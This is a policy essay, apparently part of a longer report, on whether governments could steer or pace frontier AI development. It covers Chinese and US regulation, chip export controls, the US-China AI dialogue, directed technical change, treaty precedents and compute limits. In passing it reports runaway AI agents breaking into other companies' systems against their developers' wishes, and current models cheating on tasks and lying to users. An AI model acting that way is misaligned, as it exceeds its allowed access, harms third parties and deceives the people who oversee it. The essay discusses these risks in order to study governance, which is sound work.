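China has controlled what its models may tell the public more tightly than any other aspect of their behavior. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) notes that Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Developers have worked under such rules since 2023, and their public chatbots avoid subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Chinese labs trail American ones, but their shortage of compute is more than enough to explain the gap. So a government can change how every public chatbot in a country behaves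 without an obvious loss of speed. This kind of change is relatively easy because developers can add refusals and filters after most of the training is done, whereas making an agent reliably stay within its instructions has proved much harder.

In July 2026 China brought in rules for AI companions and characters that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. In a December 2025 draft, the country's internet regulator proposed reminders after two hours of continuous use and a human who would take over when a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported before the deadline that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents. The rules changed products quickly, but they concern how companies offer companionship, so there is little reason to expect them to slow research on frontier models or make it safer.

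American states have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers safety reporting, takes effect in January 2027. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and it does not limit how fast labs develop AI. Even so, in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

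Governments also steer AI development through what they buy. The AI Action Plan told federal agencies to contract only with developers whose language models are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". Vendors have had to accept new contract terms, but it is hard to point to a frontier model that a lab rebuilt for this reason. Military demand may matter more, and it pushes developers toward different goals. Frudd reports that on September 30 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI, but Congress has not passed them. Agencies could also use their purchasing power to reward safer systems. For instance, if an agency refused to buy AI agents whose reasoning people can't monitor, every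 lab that wanted the contract would have a reason to comply.

Export controls are the measure that most clearly affects speed. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and required licences for shipping such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變*. The Institute for Progress had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, which notes that the impact of the rules depends on enforcement. If the rules closed both routes completely, Chinese labs would lose about 40 percent of that compute, which would delay them by roughly two and a half months at the rate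 used earlier.

The controls count as pacing if the test is whether they change the date, but one competitor is imposing them on the other. They also redirect Chinese industry, toward making its own chips rather than toward safety. Chinese companies may still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but they have ordered few. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent attributes the low orders to China's effort to build its own chips, in which he thinks it is probably many years behind. If that effort succeeds, later controls will have less effect.

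| Measure | What changed | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| China's content rules | Chatbots avoid forbidden subjects | No obvious loss |
| China's rules on human-like services | Companies moved to disable customised agents | None expected |
| California's SB 53 | Labs must publish frameworks and report incidents | None visible |
| US federal procurement | New contract terms on ideological bias | None visible |
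| US export controls | Chinese firms have fewer ways to get advanced chips | Slower Chinese development |

The four measures with little effect on speed deal with speech, companionship, paperwork and contracts. They support the premise that the race can be steered without slowing it much, but none required a lab to prove that it could control its most capable systems, which is the change most relevant to preventing a catastrophe.

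### From a summit to an incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not become regular. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that appeared in the White House's written account of the meeting.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and specialists disagree about what the summit meant for AI. The summit created a board of trade for "non-sensitive goods". CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets that phrase as leaving AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". China's Fudan University (2026) says the summit helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

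The more hopeful reading gained some support in September. Bessent said he was willing to discuss shared risks with China even as the administration rejected calls for a slowdown, according to Guancha's *美财长贝森特：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). On September 20 he met Vice Premier He Lifeng, and they agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent said he hoped to work out protocols for risks such as runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

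Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both texts:

| | White House, September 25 | Chinese government, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "established" | agreement "on the establishment" |
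| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use it. The dispute is mostly symbolic, since the Trump administration applies the term to all AI and the governments were still describing the same subject. The larger problem is that neither text defines an incident, and it was not clear what either government would have to tell the other.

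Progress was slow afterwards. On October 8 a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange more than warnings. They would also share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The September texts had contained only promises of an exchange of views and a channel. An exchange of testing methods would be a small example of two rivals redirecting AI development together.

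The new chip rules then came out three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote them, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the official leading the AI talks also runs a department that drafted the restrictions. On the same day, reporters asked Mao about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. According to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), she objected to "closed, exclusive small circles" and to drawing ideological lines in AI.

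Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. He said they had also agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

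VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The agreement covers more than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but it is easier to deny or reinterpret. For example, an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is still "involved" in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

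The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, which could count as the exchange due by November under a loose reading of both September texts. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had confirmed a separate session of the dialogue for November 27 and that preparations were under way within their trade consultations. It is unclear whether officials met that day. The November contacts produced no publicly known definition of an incident and no published testing method.

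### The most the relationship allows, or a base for more

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can accommodate. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation on AI. In Gan's model of two countries, too, close rivals find agreements hardest to keep. Chan calls a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

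The case for building on the channel starts from events like those of July. Runaway American agents might, for example, break into a Chinese power company. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A warning could prevent retaliation for an accident. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expects this sort of unauthorised access to be a likely trigger for a notice. Chan suggests a threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would separate research accidents from deliberate attacks, and would have both leaders told quickly of any threat to nuclear command systems.

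Triolo also writes that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its big AI companies report serious incidents, the two would have to agree on a threshold, and the channel would probably need technical staff. In the US, SB 53 provides part of that reporting system, but developers send their reports to a California state office rather than to the people who would warn Beijing. A federal reporting rule would be a modest step and wouldn't slow any training runs.

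A channel also helps only if both governments are willing to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. AI incidents might be even more awkward to discuss, because an honest account of what an agent did reveals some of its capabilities. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Incident notices also cover failures rather than how fast each side is developing AI, so they can't provide the monitoring that a pacing agreement would need.

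Shared testing methods could do more to redirect the race. Neither country has to slow down to use them, and a common way of measuring dangerous abilities would help if they ever negotiated limits. But the benefit could be small while the race continues, since in Gan's model, sharing safety knowledge helps mainly when the leader also slows down.

The record so far supports McGuire's view of the present. Two months after the September summit, the governments had added an unwritten understanding on military AI and a promise to compare methods. But this doesn't show that rivalry will end the talks. Beijing said the November chip rules violated the leaders' understandings, yet it let the Shenzhen meeting go ahead and afterwards extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony. Hindustan Times suggests that Xi wants stable relations before a party leadership congress in 2027.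 That motive has little to do with AI, and the AI talks are part of the trade consultations, so a breakdown over tariffs or minerals could end them too. Sisson expects no breakthrough but thinks that even a modest agreement could be a foundation. The first good evidence that she is right would be a written definition of an incident, followed by a notice sent by one of the governments.

### Whose values

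If Washington and Beijing agreed to steer AI, they would still have to agree on the goals. Both say they want humans in control, but that leaves open which humans would have control and what they would use it for. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, describes three ways their rivalry could determine AI's values.

In Drexel's model of "breakaway dominance", one country wins a decisive technical lead and its values spread with its power, as British institutions spread with steam engines. A government that believes this has little reason to think about values, because it expects its own to spread if it wins. Drexel considers such a lead unlikely because Chinese labs trail by only months, and he notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. He wrote in June 2026, before METR found that the pace at which Anthropic was improving its models had roughly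 doubled. If AI research keeps accelerating, a decisive lead becomes more plausible than he suggests.

In the "encoded values" model, each country builds its values into its AI systems and competes to spread them. Drexel thinks China does this more deliberately. It requires socialist values in its models and exports surveillance systems as part of "smart cities", while American companies publish principles that he often considers window dressing. He warns against American complacency by citing the internet, which American engineers designed to resist central control but Chinese officials turned into an instrument of censorship. He fears that cheap authoritarian AI will outsell slightly better American products around the world.

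Drexel underestimates how deliberately the American government has steered AI, though he may not like the direction. The AI Action Plan asked officials to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. Chinese regulators require the agreement that American evaluators treat as a fault, so a model could not satisfy both, however well its developers had solved the technical problem of alignment.

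Drexel's last model is the "emergent control regime", a set of shared rules that rivals build up over decades because each finds them useful, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. He expects any such rules to fall far short of what idealists want, and cites bilateral exercises in attacking each other's models to find weaknesses as an unrealistic proposal. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods, announced less than five months later, is fairly close to that proposal. Drexel wants a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should be for. This would help the United States decide on a direction but would not persuade China to share it.

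The two governments' interests overlap most in keeping AI under control. Neither wants AI agents that break into hospitals' systems against their developers' wishes, and each can help the other prevent that without agreeing about censorship or elections. This cooperation would also make AI more obedient to a government that uses it to watch its own people.

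## Evidence from technologies whose direction was changed

Governments have done little so far to change how labs build their most capable AI systems. In other industries, they have changed what companies invent, and economists have measured some of the results. Rival states have also signed treaties to redirect dangerous technologies, with very mixed success.

### Why research follows the leader

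Economists who study directed technical change assume that inventors work on whatever they expect to pay best. For example, inventors made air conditioners cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after oil prices jumped. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) cites this finding and models the combined effect of such choices.

In their model, an economy produces goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy. Each scientist chooses which input's machines to improve. The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

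$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d} = \frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\frac{L_c}{L_d}\,\frac{A_c}{A_d}$$

Here $\eta$ is the chance that research succeeds, $p$ is the price of the input, $L$ is the number of workers who use the machines, $A$ is how good the existing machines are, and $\alpha$ is the machines' share in production. The backward technology's output is scarce, so it sells at a higher price, which attracts scientists. But the advanced technology gives them more accumulated knowledge to build on, and it also has the larger market when buyers can easily substitute one input for the other.

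The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$, which measures how readily buyers switch between the clean and dirty inputs when relative prices change. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and scientists prefer to work on the technology that is already ahead, which extends its lead and gives the next scientists more reason to choose it. Without intervention, production of the dirty input grows until it causes an environmental disaster.

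Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, $\alpha$ is one third, and research improves a technology by 2 percent a year when every scientist works on it. The formulas then give roughly these results:

| Elasticity | Profit from clean research, relative to dirty | Dirty output long after a temporary subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (strong substitutes) | 40% | Shrinks 2% a year |
| 1.2 (weak substitutes) | 91% | Grows 0.4% a year |
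| 0.5 (complements) | 126% | Grows 1% a year |

In the first row, a government has to pay scientists a lot to work on clean machines, but it can stop after about 35 years. By then clean machines have caught up, and scientists choose to work on them without a subsidy. Waiting ten years to start adds ten years of subsidy, because dirty machines improve in the meantime.

In the second row, scientists also stay with clean research once the subsidy has lasted long enough. But better clean machines make the economy richer, and a richer economy produces more of the dirty input. Preventing a disaster therefore takes permanent regulation. With complements, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on what scientists work on, and only an end to economic growth prevents the disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues consider strong substitutes the most realistic case for energy.

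They also find that the best policy combines a tax on the dirty input, to reduce current pollution, with a subsidy for clean research, to influence future technology. A tax alone would have to be needlessly high to achieve both.

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the model, adds a second country. The best policy covers both countries, but regulation in the richer North alone may be enough if the inputs are close substitutes. This is encouraging for the United States, since Chinese labs learn much from American ones. But a country that burns coal only wants cheap energy, whereas a military rival might want the dangerous version of AI for what it can do.

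### Cars and vaccines

Hémous (2024), one of the model's creators, writes in *Green Innovation* that evidence is mounting that innovation responds to policy. Some of the best evidence comes from the car industry. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005 in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. To leave out minor inventions, they included only inventions whose owners had sought patents in Europe, Japan and the United States.

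Taxes make fuel prices change differently in different countries. Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, weighted toward the countries where it had sought patents before 1986, because firms protect inventions where they expect to sell. This let the researchers compare firms that faced different price changes in the same year.

Firms facing 10 percent higher fuel prices produced about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Firms with a 10 percent larger stock of dirty patents produced 5 to 6 percent more new dirty patents, but only 1.4 percent more clean ones. Firms that already had more clean patents also produced more new clean ones, and inventors tended to follow what other firms in the same country were working on.

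Aghion and colleagues then simulated future innovation at different fuel prices. At 2005 prices, accumulated clean knowledge overtakes dirty knowledge only well after 2030. A permanent worldwide price increase of 40 percent brings that forward to 2020, but with a 10 percent increase it still happens after 2030. So prices can redirect research, but in this industry it would have taken a large increase and 15 years.

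The study measures patents, not how many clean cars people drive. Public spending on research into efficient transport had no significant effect, which the researchers call surprising. When they treated hybrids as improved combustion cars, the estimated effect of fuel prices on clean patents fell by a third and was no longer statistically significant. The main results held when they left hybrids out.

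Vaccines are an example of a government enlarging the market for something it wants. Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 the government protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 federal health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu shots in full. Vaccine research was growing anyway, so Finkelstein compared these diseases with others that the policies did not affect.

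The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new clinical trials. For each extra dollar of expected annual revenue, companies invested about 6 cents more a year. But Finkelstein found no increase in patents or in new animal trials, which come earlier in development. Her data on those stages were poorer, so she may have missed an effect. It is also plausible that companies were testing existing ideas rather than developing new ones.

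Finkelstein concludes that the extra trials were wasteful for most of the diseases, because companies were mainly taking customers from one another. For one disease, however, the benefits from new vaccines exceeded those from wider use of the old one.

If the same ratio held for AI, a government that promised to buy $10 billion of safer systems a year would attract about $600 million of research. Finkelstein's results suggest that much of it would go into finishing products that labs already knew how to make. That might be enough to get better monitoring tools into use, but it would help less with problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, such as controlling a system much more intelligent than its developers.

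### Ozone, nuclear tests and germ warfare

Carmakers and vaccine companies had to obey the governments that changed their incentives. Treaties between rivals are harder because a government that breaks one may gain an advantage.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded in moving industry away from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely gave up when regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986 as a treaty came closer. The original agreement required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments ended production in those countries by 1996. Poorer countries had more time and a fund to help them convert their factories.

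The treaty almost completely halted production of the chemicals, but it redirected the industry. People kept their refrigerators, and DuPont sold the new coolants. DuPont's behaviour is close to what the theory of directed technical change predicts. Substitutes were not ready when governments began to negotiate, but the expectation of a rule created a market for them.

The treaty lasted partly because countries had little reason to break it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits worth more than $3.5 trillion. Even if the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have been more than $1.3 trillion. Cutting CFCs was therefore worthwhile for the United States whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed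 out, so a producer could not just move to one of those countries and export from there.

Some people still violated the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Researchers later used air measurements to trace much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Substitutes can also cause new problems. Many of the replacement coolants are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

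The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 changed much less. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because the Americans and Soviets could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Both countries then moved their testing underground, where about three quarters of their Cold War tests took place, most of them after the treaty. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to around 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

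The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty redirected nuclear testing underground without halting the arms race, and there is little sign that it slowed the race. It did greatly reduce radioactive fallout, which benefited people living downwind. The signatories kept to it because other countries could detect tests in the open and because each could still develop the weapons it wanted. France and China never signed and continued to test in the atmosphere for years.

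A rule that covered only released AI models could have a similar effect. The public would see fewer accidents, while labs continued to use their most capable systems internally. Labs might find the rule easy to accept for that reason.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in 1972, banned the development and production of biological weapons but allowed work for protective or peaceful purposes. The United States had already halted and redirected its own work unilaterally. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and part of its main laboratory site became a cancer research centre.

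The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make civilian drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

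The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and inspectors would have struggled to tell legal research from weapons work, because a laboratory needs many of the same microbes and machines to make a vaccine as to make a weapon. The Soviet program hid its real purpose behind a legal one. American restraint may not have reassured Moscow, since Soviet officials reportedly suspected that the Americans had continued in secret.

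### How close a substitute safer AI is

The switch away from ozone-depleting refrigerants worked because buyers wanted cold food and didn't care which gas kept it cold. Some kinds of safer AI come close to being this kind of replacement. A company that wants an agent to fix its software gains nothing if the agent also attacks another company's software. An agent that reliably stays within its instructions would be an excellent substitute for one that doesn't, provided it fixed the software equally well.

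In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, close substitutes help only if someone acts early. Buyers choose whichever product is slightly better, so research concentrates on the leader. If models that reason in ways people can't read become more capable, labs will learn more about building them, readable models will fall further behind, and switching back will take longer. But acting early is hard. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, cites David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma that a technology is easy to control while it is new, but its harms become apparent only once control is difficult. The agent break-ins of 2026 have made some harms clear while the technology is still changing quickly, so this may be a relatively good time to act.

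Narrower systems are weaker substitutes. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may serve a drug company better than a general agent would, but it can't also write contracts and run a help desk. A ban on general agents would have to stay in place, because customers would still want something that no combination of narrow tools quite provides. For a lab that wants to automate its own research, or a government that wants a decisive military advantage, a system that can't meet that goal is hardly a substitute.

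Alignment research may instead be a complement to capability, since an agent is of little use unless it can both do the work and follow instructions. In the model, when two technologies are complements, research shifts toward whichever is less advanced. This is a more formal version of Zuckerberg's argument that customers will force labs to care about alignment. It also suggests that capability would keep growing along with alignment, so subsidising alignment would not by itself turn labs away from more powerful systems. The comparison with energy is imperfect, because alignment research is supposed to make capable AI less dangerous, whereas clean energy doesn't make coal less dirty.

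Somebody also has to pay the extra cost of changing a technology's direction. Drivers paid higher fuel taxes, taxpayers paid for flu shots, and rich countries helped poor ones pay to replace CFCs. AI customers have little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe, so either taxpayers would have to pay for it or a common rule would have to raise every lab's costs.

Governments' ability to steer a general-purpose technology by its use depends on where they can see that use. CFCs had many uses, but the treaty limited production, which took place in a modest number of factories, so governments could control CFCs without having to police each use. Good and bad uses of biological research look alike from outside, and a ban on the bad ones failed. A trained AI model presents a similar difficulty, because the same model can help a doctor or an attacker. The compute needed to train it is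 more like CFC production, which could be limited at the source. Governments can therefore regulate fairly easily what a public medical chatbot does, but this gives them little control over what a lab does with the model behind it.

### Acemoglu's programme for AI

Acemoglu's programme for AI builds on his complaint that companies favour automation over tools that help workers. He is especially critical of "so-so automation", which *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes as good enough for companies to adopt but not good enough to raise productivity much. Self-checkout machines are a common example, because workers lose their jobs and customers gain very little.

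In 2023, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing labour and machines more equally, putting public money into technology that complements workers, restricting surveillance at work, and building up AI expertise inside the government. The experts would advise agencies on whether products marketed as helping teachers or nurses actually do so.

The tax proposal addresses an imbalance. In 2020 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. A company can therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine, even if the machine is no more productive.

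The effect of a tax change depends on how capable the machine is. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year, including a 25 percent tax on the wage. An AI assistant costs $10,000 and doubles the worker's output, so the amount one worker produces unaided now costs $35,000. An autonomous agent that does the whole job also costs $10,000. Abolishing the tax would lower the cost with the assistant to $29,000, still almost three times the cost of the agent. With the tax in place, the assistant would have to make the worker seven times as productive to match the agent's cost.

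The proposal would do more good while agents still make enough mistakes that a company has to keep the worker. During that period an agent saves the company little, so a modest tax difference could decide which product it buys. This is another reason to act early. It is also a reason to doubt that balancing the taxes would be enough if AI became able to do most jobs alone.

Public AI research has far less money than industry. Chesterman notes that in 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind lab alone. Industry produced nearly all the significant models of 2022. Private spending has grown greatly since then, so a public programme could hardly compete at the frontier. It could still pay for things that labs neglect, such as teaching tools for poor schools or independent tests of safety methods.

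None of this deals directly with loss of control. A system that works alongside people gives them more chances to notice when it goes wrong. But a worker who accepts an AI's suggestions without reading them provides little protection, and a lab could sell helpful assistants while training autonomous agents for its own use.

### Changing the tests

Researchers might also redirect AI without any new law. Labs compete for high scores on benchmarks, so whoever designs the benchmarks has some influence over what labs build. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's benchmarks push labs in the wrong direction, because most of them measure whether an AI working alone can beat a person working alone. This implicitly makes replacing the person the goal.

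They say such tests give little weight to abilities that matter in a partner. An AI earns points for a confident answer but seldom for asking what the user meant, admitting doubt or helping the user learn. They cite research showing that the most accurate AI can be a worse teammate, because people struggle to predict when it will be wrong.

Their alternative is to measure how well people and AI work together. In a first version, programmers would fix real bugs in open-source software. One group would work alone, a second would work with an AI in real time, a third would hand the AI tasks and return later, and in a fourth the AI would work alone. Researchers would measure how many bugs were fixed and how long it took. They would also check whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, and whether they were better programmers afterwards without the AI.

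That last measure is valuable because an ordinary benchmark can't detect a tool that makes people faster today and less skilled next year. But human tests are slow, expensive and noisy, so Kulveit and colleagues would keep the existing tests for quick checks, use simulated people for intermediate ones and save real participants for systems close to release. They admit that simulated people probably show too little fatigue and bias.

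The paper makes a good case that benchmarks affect research, but it doesn't show that new ones would change what labs sell. Employers who want to cut wages will still pay for autonomous systems, whatever the benchmarks measure. If the AI alone fixed as many faults as the teams did, the proposed experiment would also give employers a reason to replace the programmers. Tests of human-AI teams would probably have more influence if hospitals, schools and government agencies required good results before buying a system, because labs would then need good scores to make those sales.

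### What governments might get wrong

Governments have often backed the wrong technology. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build AI on specialised computers that used formal logic. Cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them, and the later breakthroughs in AI came from a different approach. Several European governments taxed diesel less than petrol, partly because diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide, and their cities had dirtier air as a result.

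This is a strong argument against choosing a particular design, but a weaker one against charging for harm. Officials could tax fuel without knowing whether batteries or hydrogen would win. In the study of car patents, fuel taxes had a clear effect, while public research spending did not. The equivalent for AI would be to make labs pay for the risk they create, through liability or a tax, and let them find the cheapest way to reduce it.

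Nobody can measure an AI model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way an official can calculate the carbon in a litre of petrol. Liability works reasonably well for a break-in at a hospital, but badly for a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave no working courts. Governments would have to use substitutes for the risk, such as how much a model can do unsupervised or whether people can follow its reasoning. Having to choose these substitutes brings back some of the danger of picking badly.

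The other serious objection is that support for good uses of AI also advances AI in general. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that improving oil rigs does not improve solar panels, though they say their results still hold if some knowledge passes between the two. Different uses of AI share a great deal of knowledge. Researchers who wanted to make AI safer did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce ones they prefer. The technique also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use, and the revenue pays for more capable models.

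A subsidy for AI in medicine could work the same way. If the money trains a better general model, which a lab then applies to cancer, it also advances the model's other capabilities. If it pays for clinical trials of drugs that existing models have suggested, patients benefit while frontier models hardly become more capable. By the same test, repairing hospital software and stockpiling vaccines are also good uses of the money, because they protect people from misuse of AI without making any model more capable.

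## Whether a halt or a change of direction could be verified

A government can pay for drug trials without asking anyone abroad, but under a limit on frontier AI, each country would want proof that its rival was complying too. Most of the detailed work on how to get that proof comes from people who want a halt or something close to one.

### The case for halting

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the ban. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political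 strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) adds five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The institute now counts about 134,000 signatures.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted a treaty and explained the reasons for it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Training an AI model sets billions or trillions of numbers inside it. Nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. Current models still cheat on tasks and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent it. The hardest problems will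 probably appear only in systems capable of overpowering people, when nobody would get a second attempt at solving them.

If all this is true, redirecting the race isn't enough. A lab that spends a quarter of its compute on safety, but still doesn't know how to align a superhuman system, will build a misaligned one at about the same time as it would have otherwise. Changing priorities helps only if it leads to a solution in time, and competitors don't wait for one. Many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, according to Scher and colleagues, who consider even that unacceptable because governments strictly regulate nuclear plants to prevent much less likely and much smaller disasters.

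Scher and colleagues also reject two hopes that people who favour redirecting the race often rely on. The first is that AI systems could do the alignment research. They reply that an AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, while one capable of solving it may not be trustworthy. The second is that people could build defences first. They reply that some attacks may always take fewer resources than defending against them, and that attackers might have the advantage for a while even where defenders would eventually win.

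This is a strong argument against relying on redirection alone, but it also makes a halt hard to end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, but they would have to build that record on models no more capable than the treaty allows. If the hardest problems appear only in much more capable systems, success on weaker ones wouldn't prove that anyone had solved those problems.

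Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the alternative is worse for freedom too, because ten people or fewer might control an obedient superintelligence.

### How inspectors would check a halt

The draft treaty would ban training runs that take more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those that take between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about $4 \times 10^{24}$, so the ban would cover new models trained with that many operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

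The two limits fit together fairly well. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed would take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and about two years to perform $10^{24}$. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore easily evade the approval rule, but would take much longer to break the ban.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what governments would need to enforce such a regime and how they could lose that ability. Tracking new chips is the easiest part, because a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print circuits. Inspectors at the factories could record where each chip goes.

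Chips already in use are harder to find, although most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which satellite images and electricity records can reveal. Smuggled chips leave no such records, and a government may refuse to let foreigners into a military site even if it has nothing to hide.

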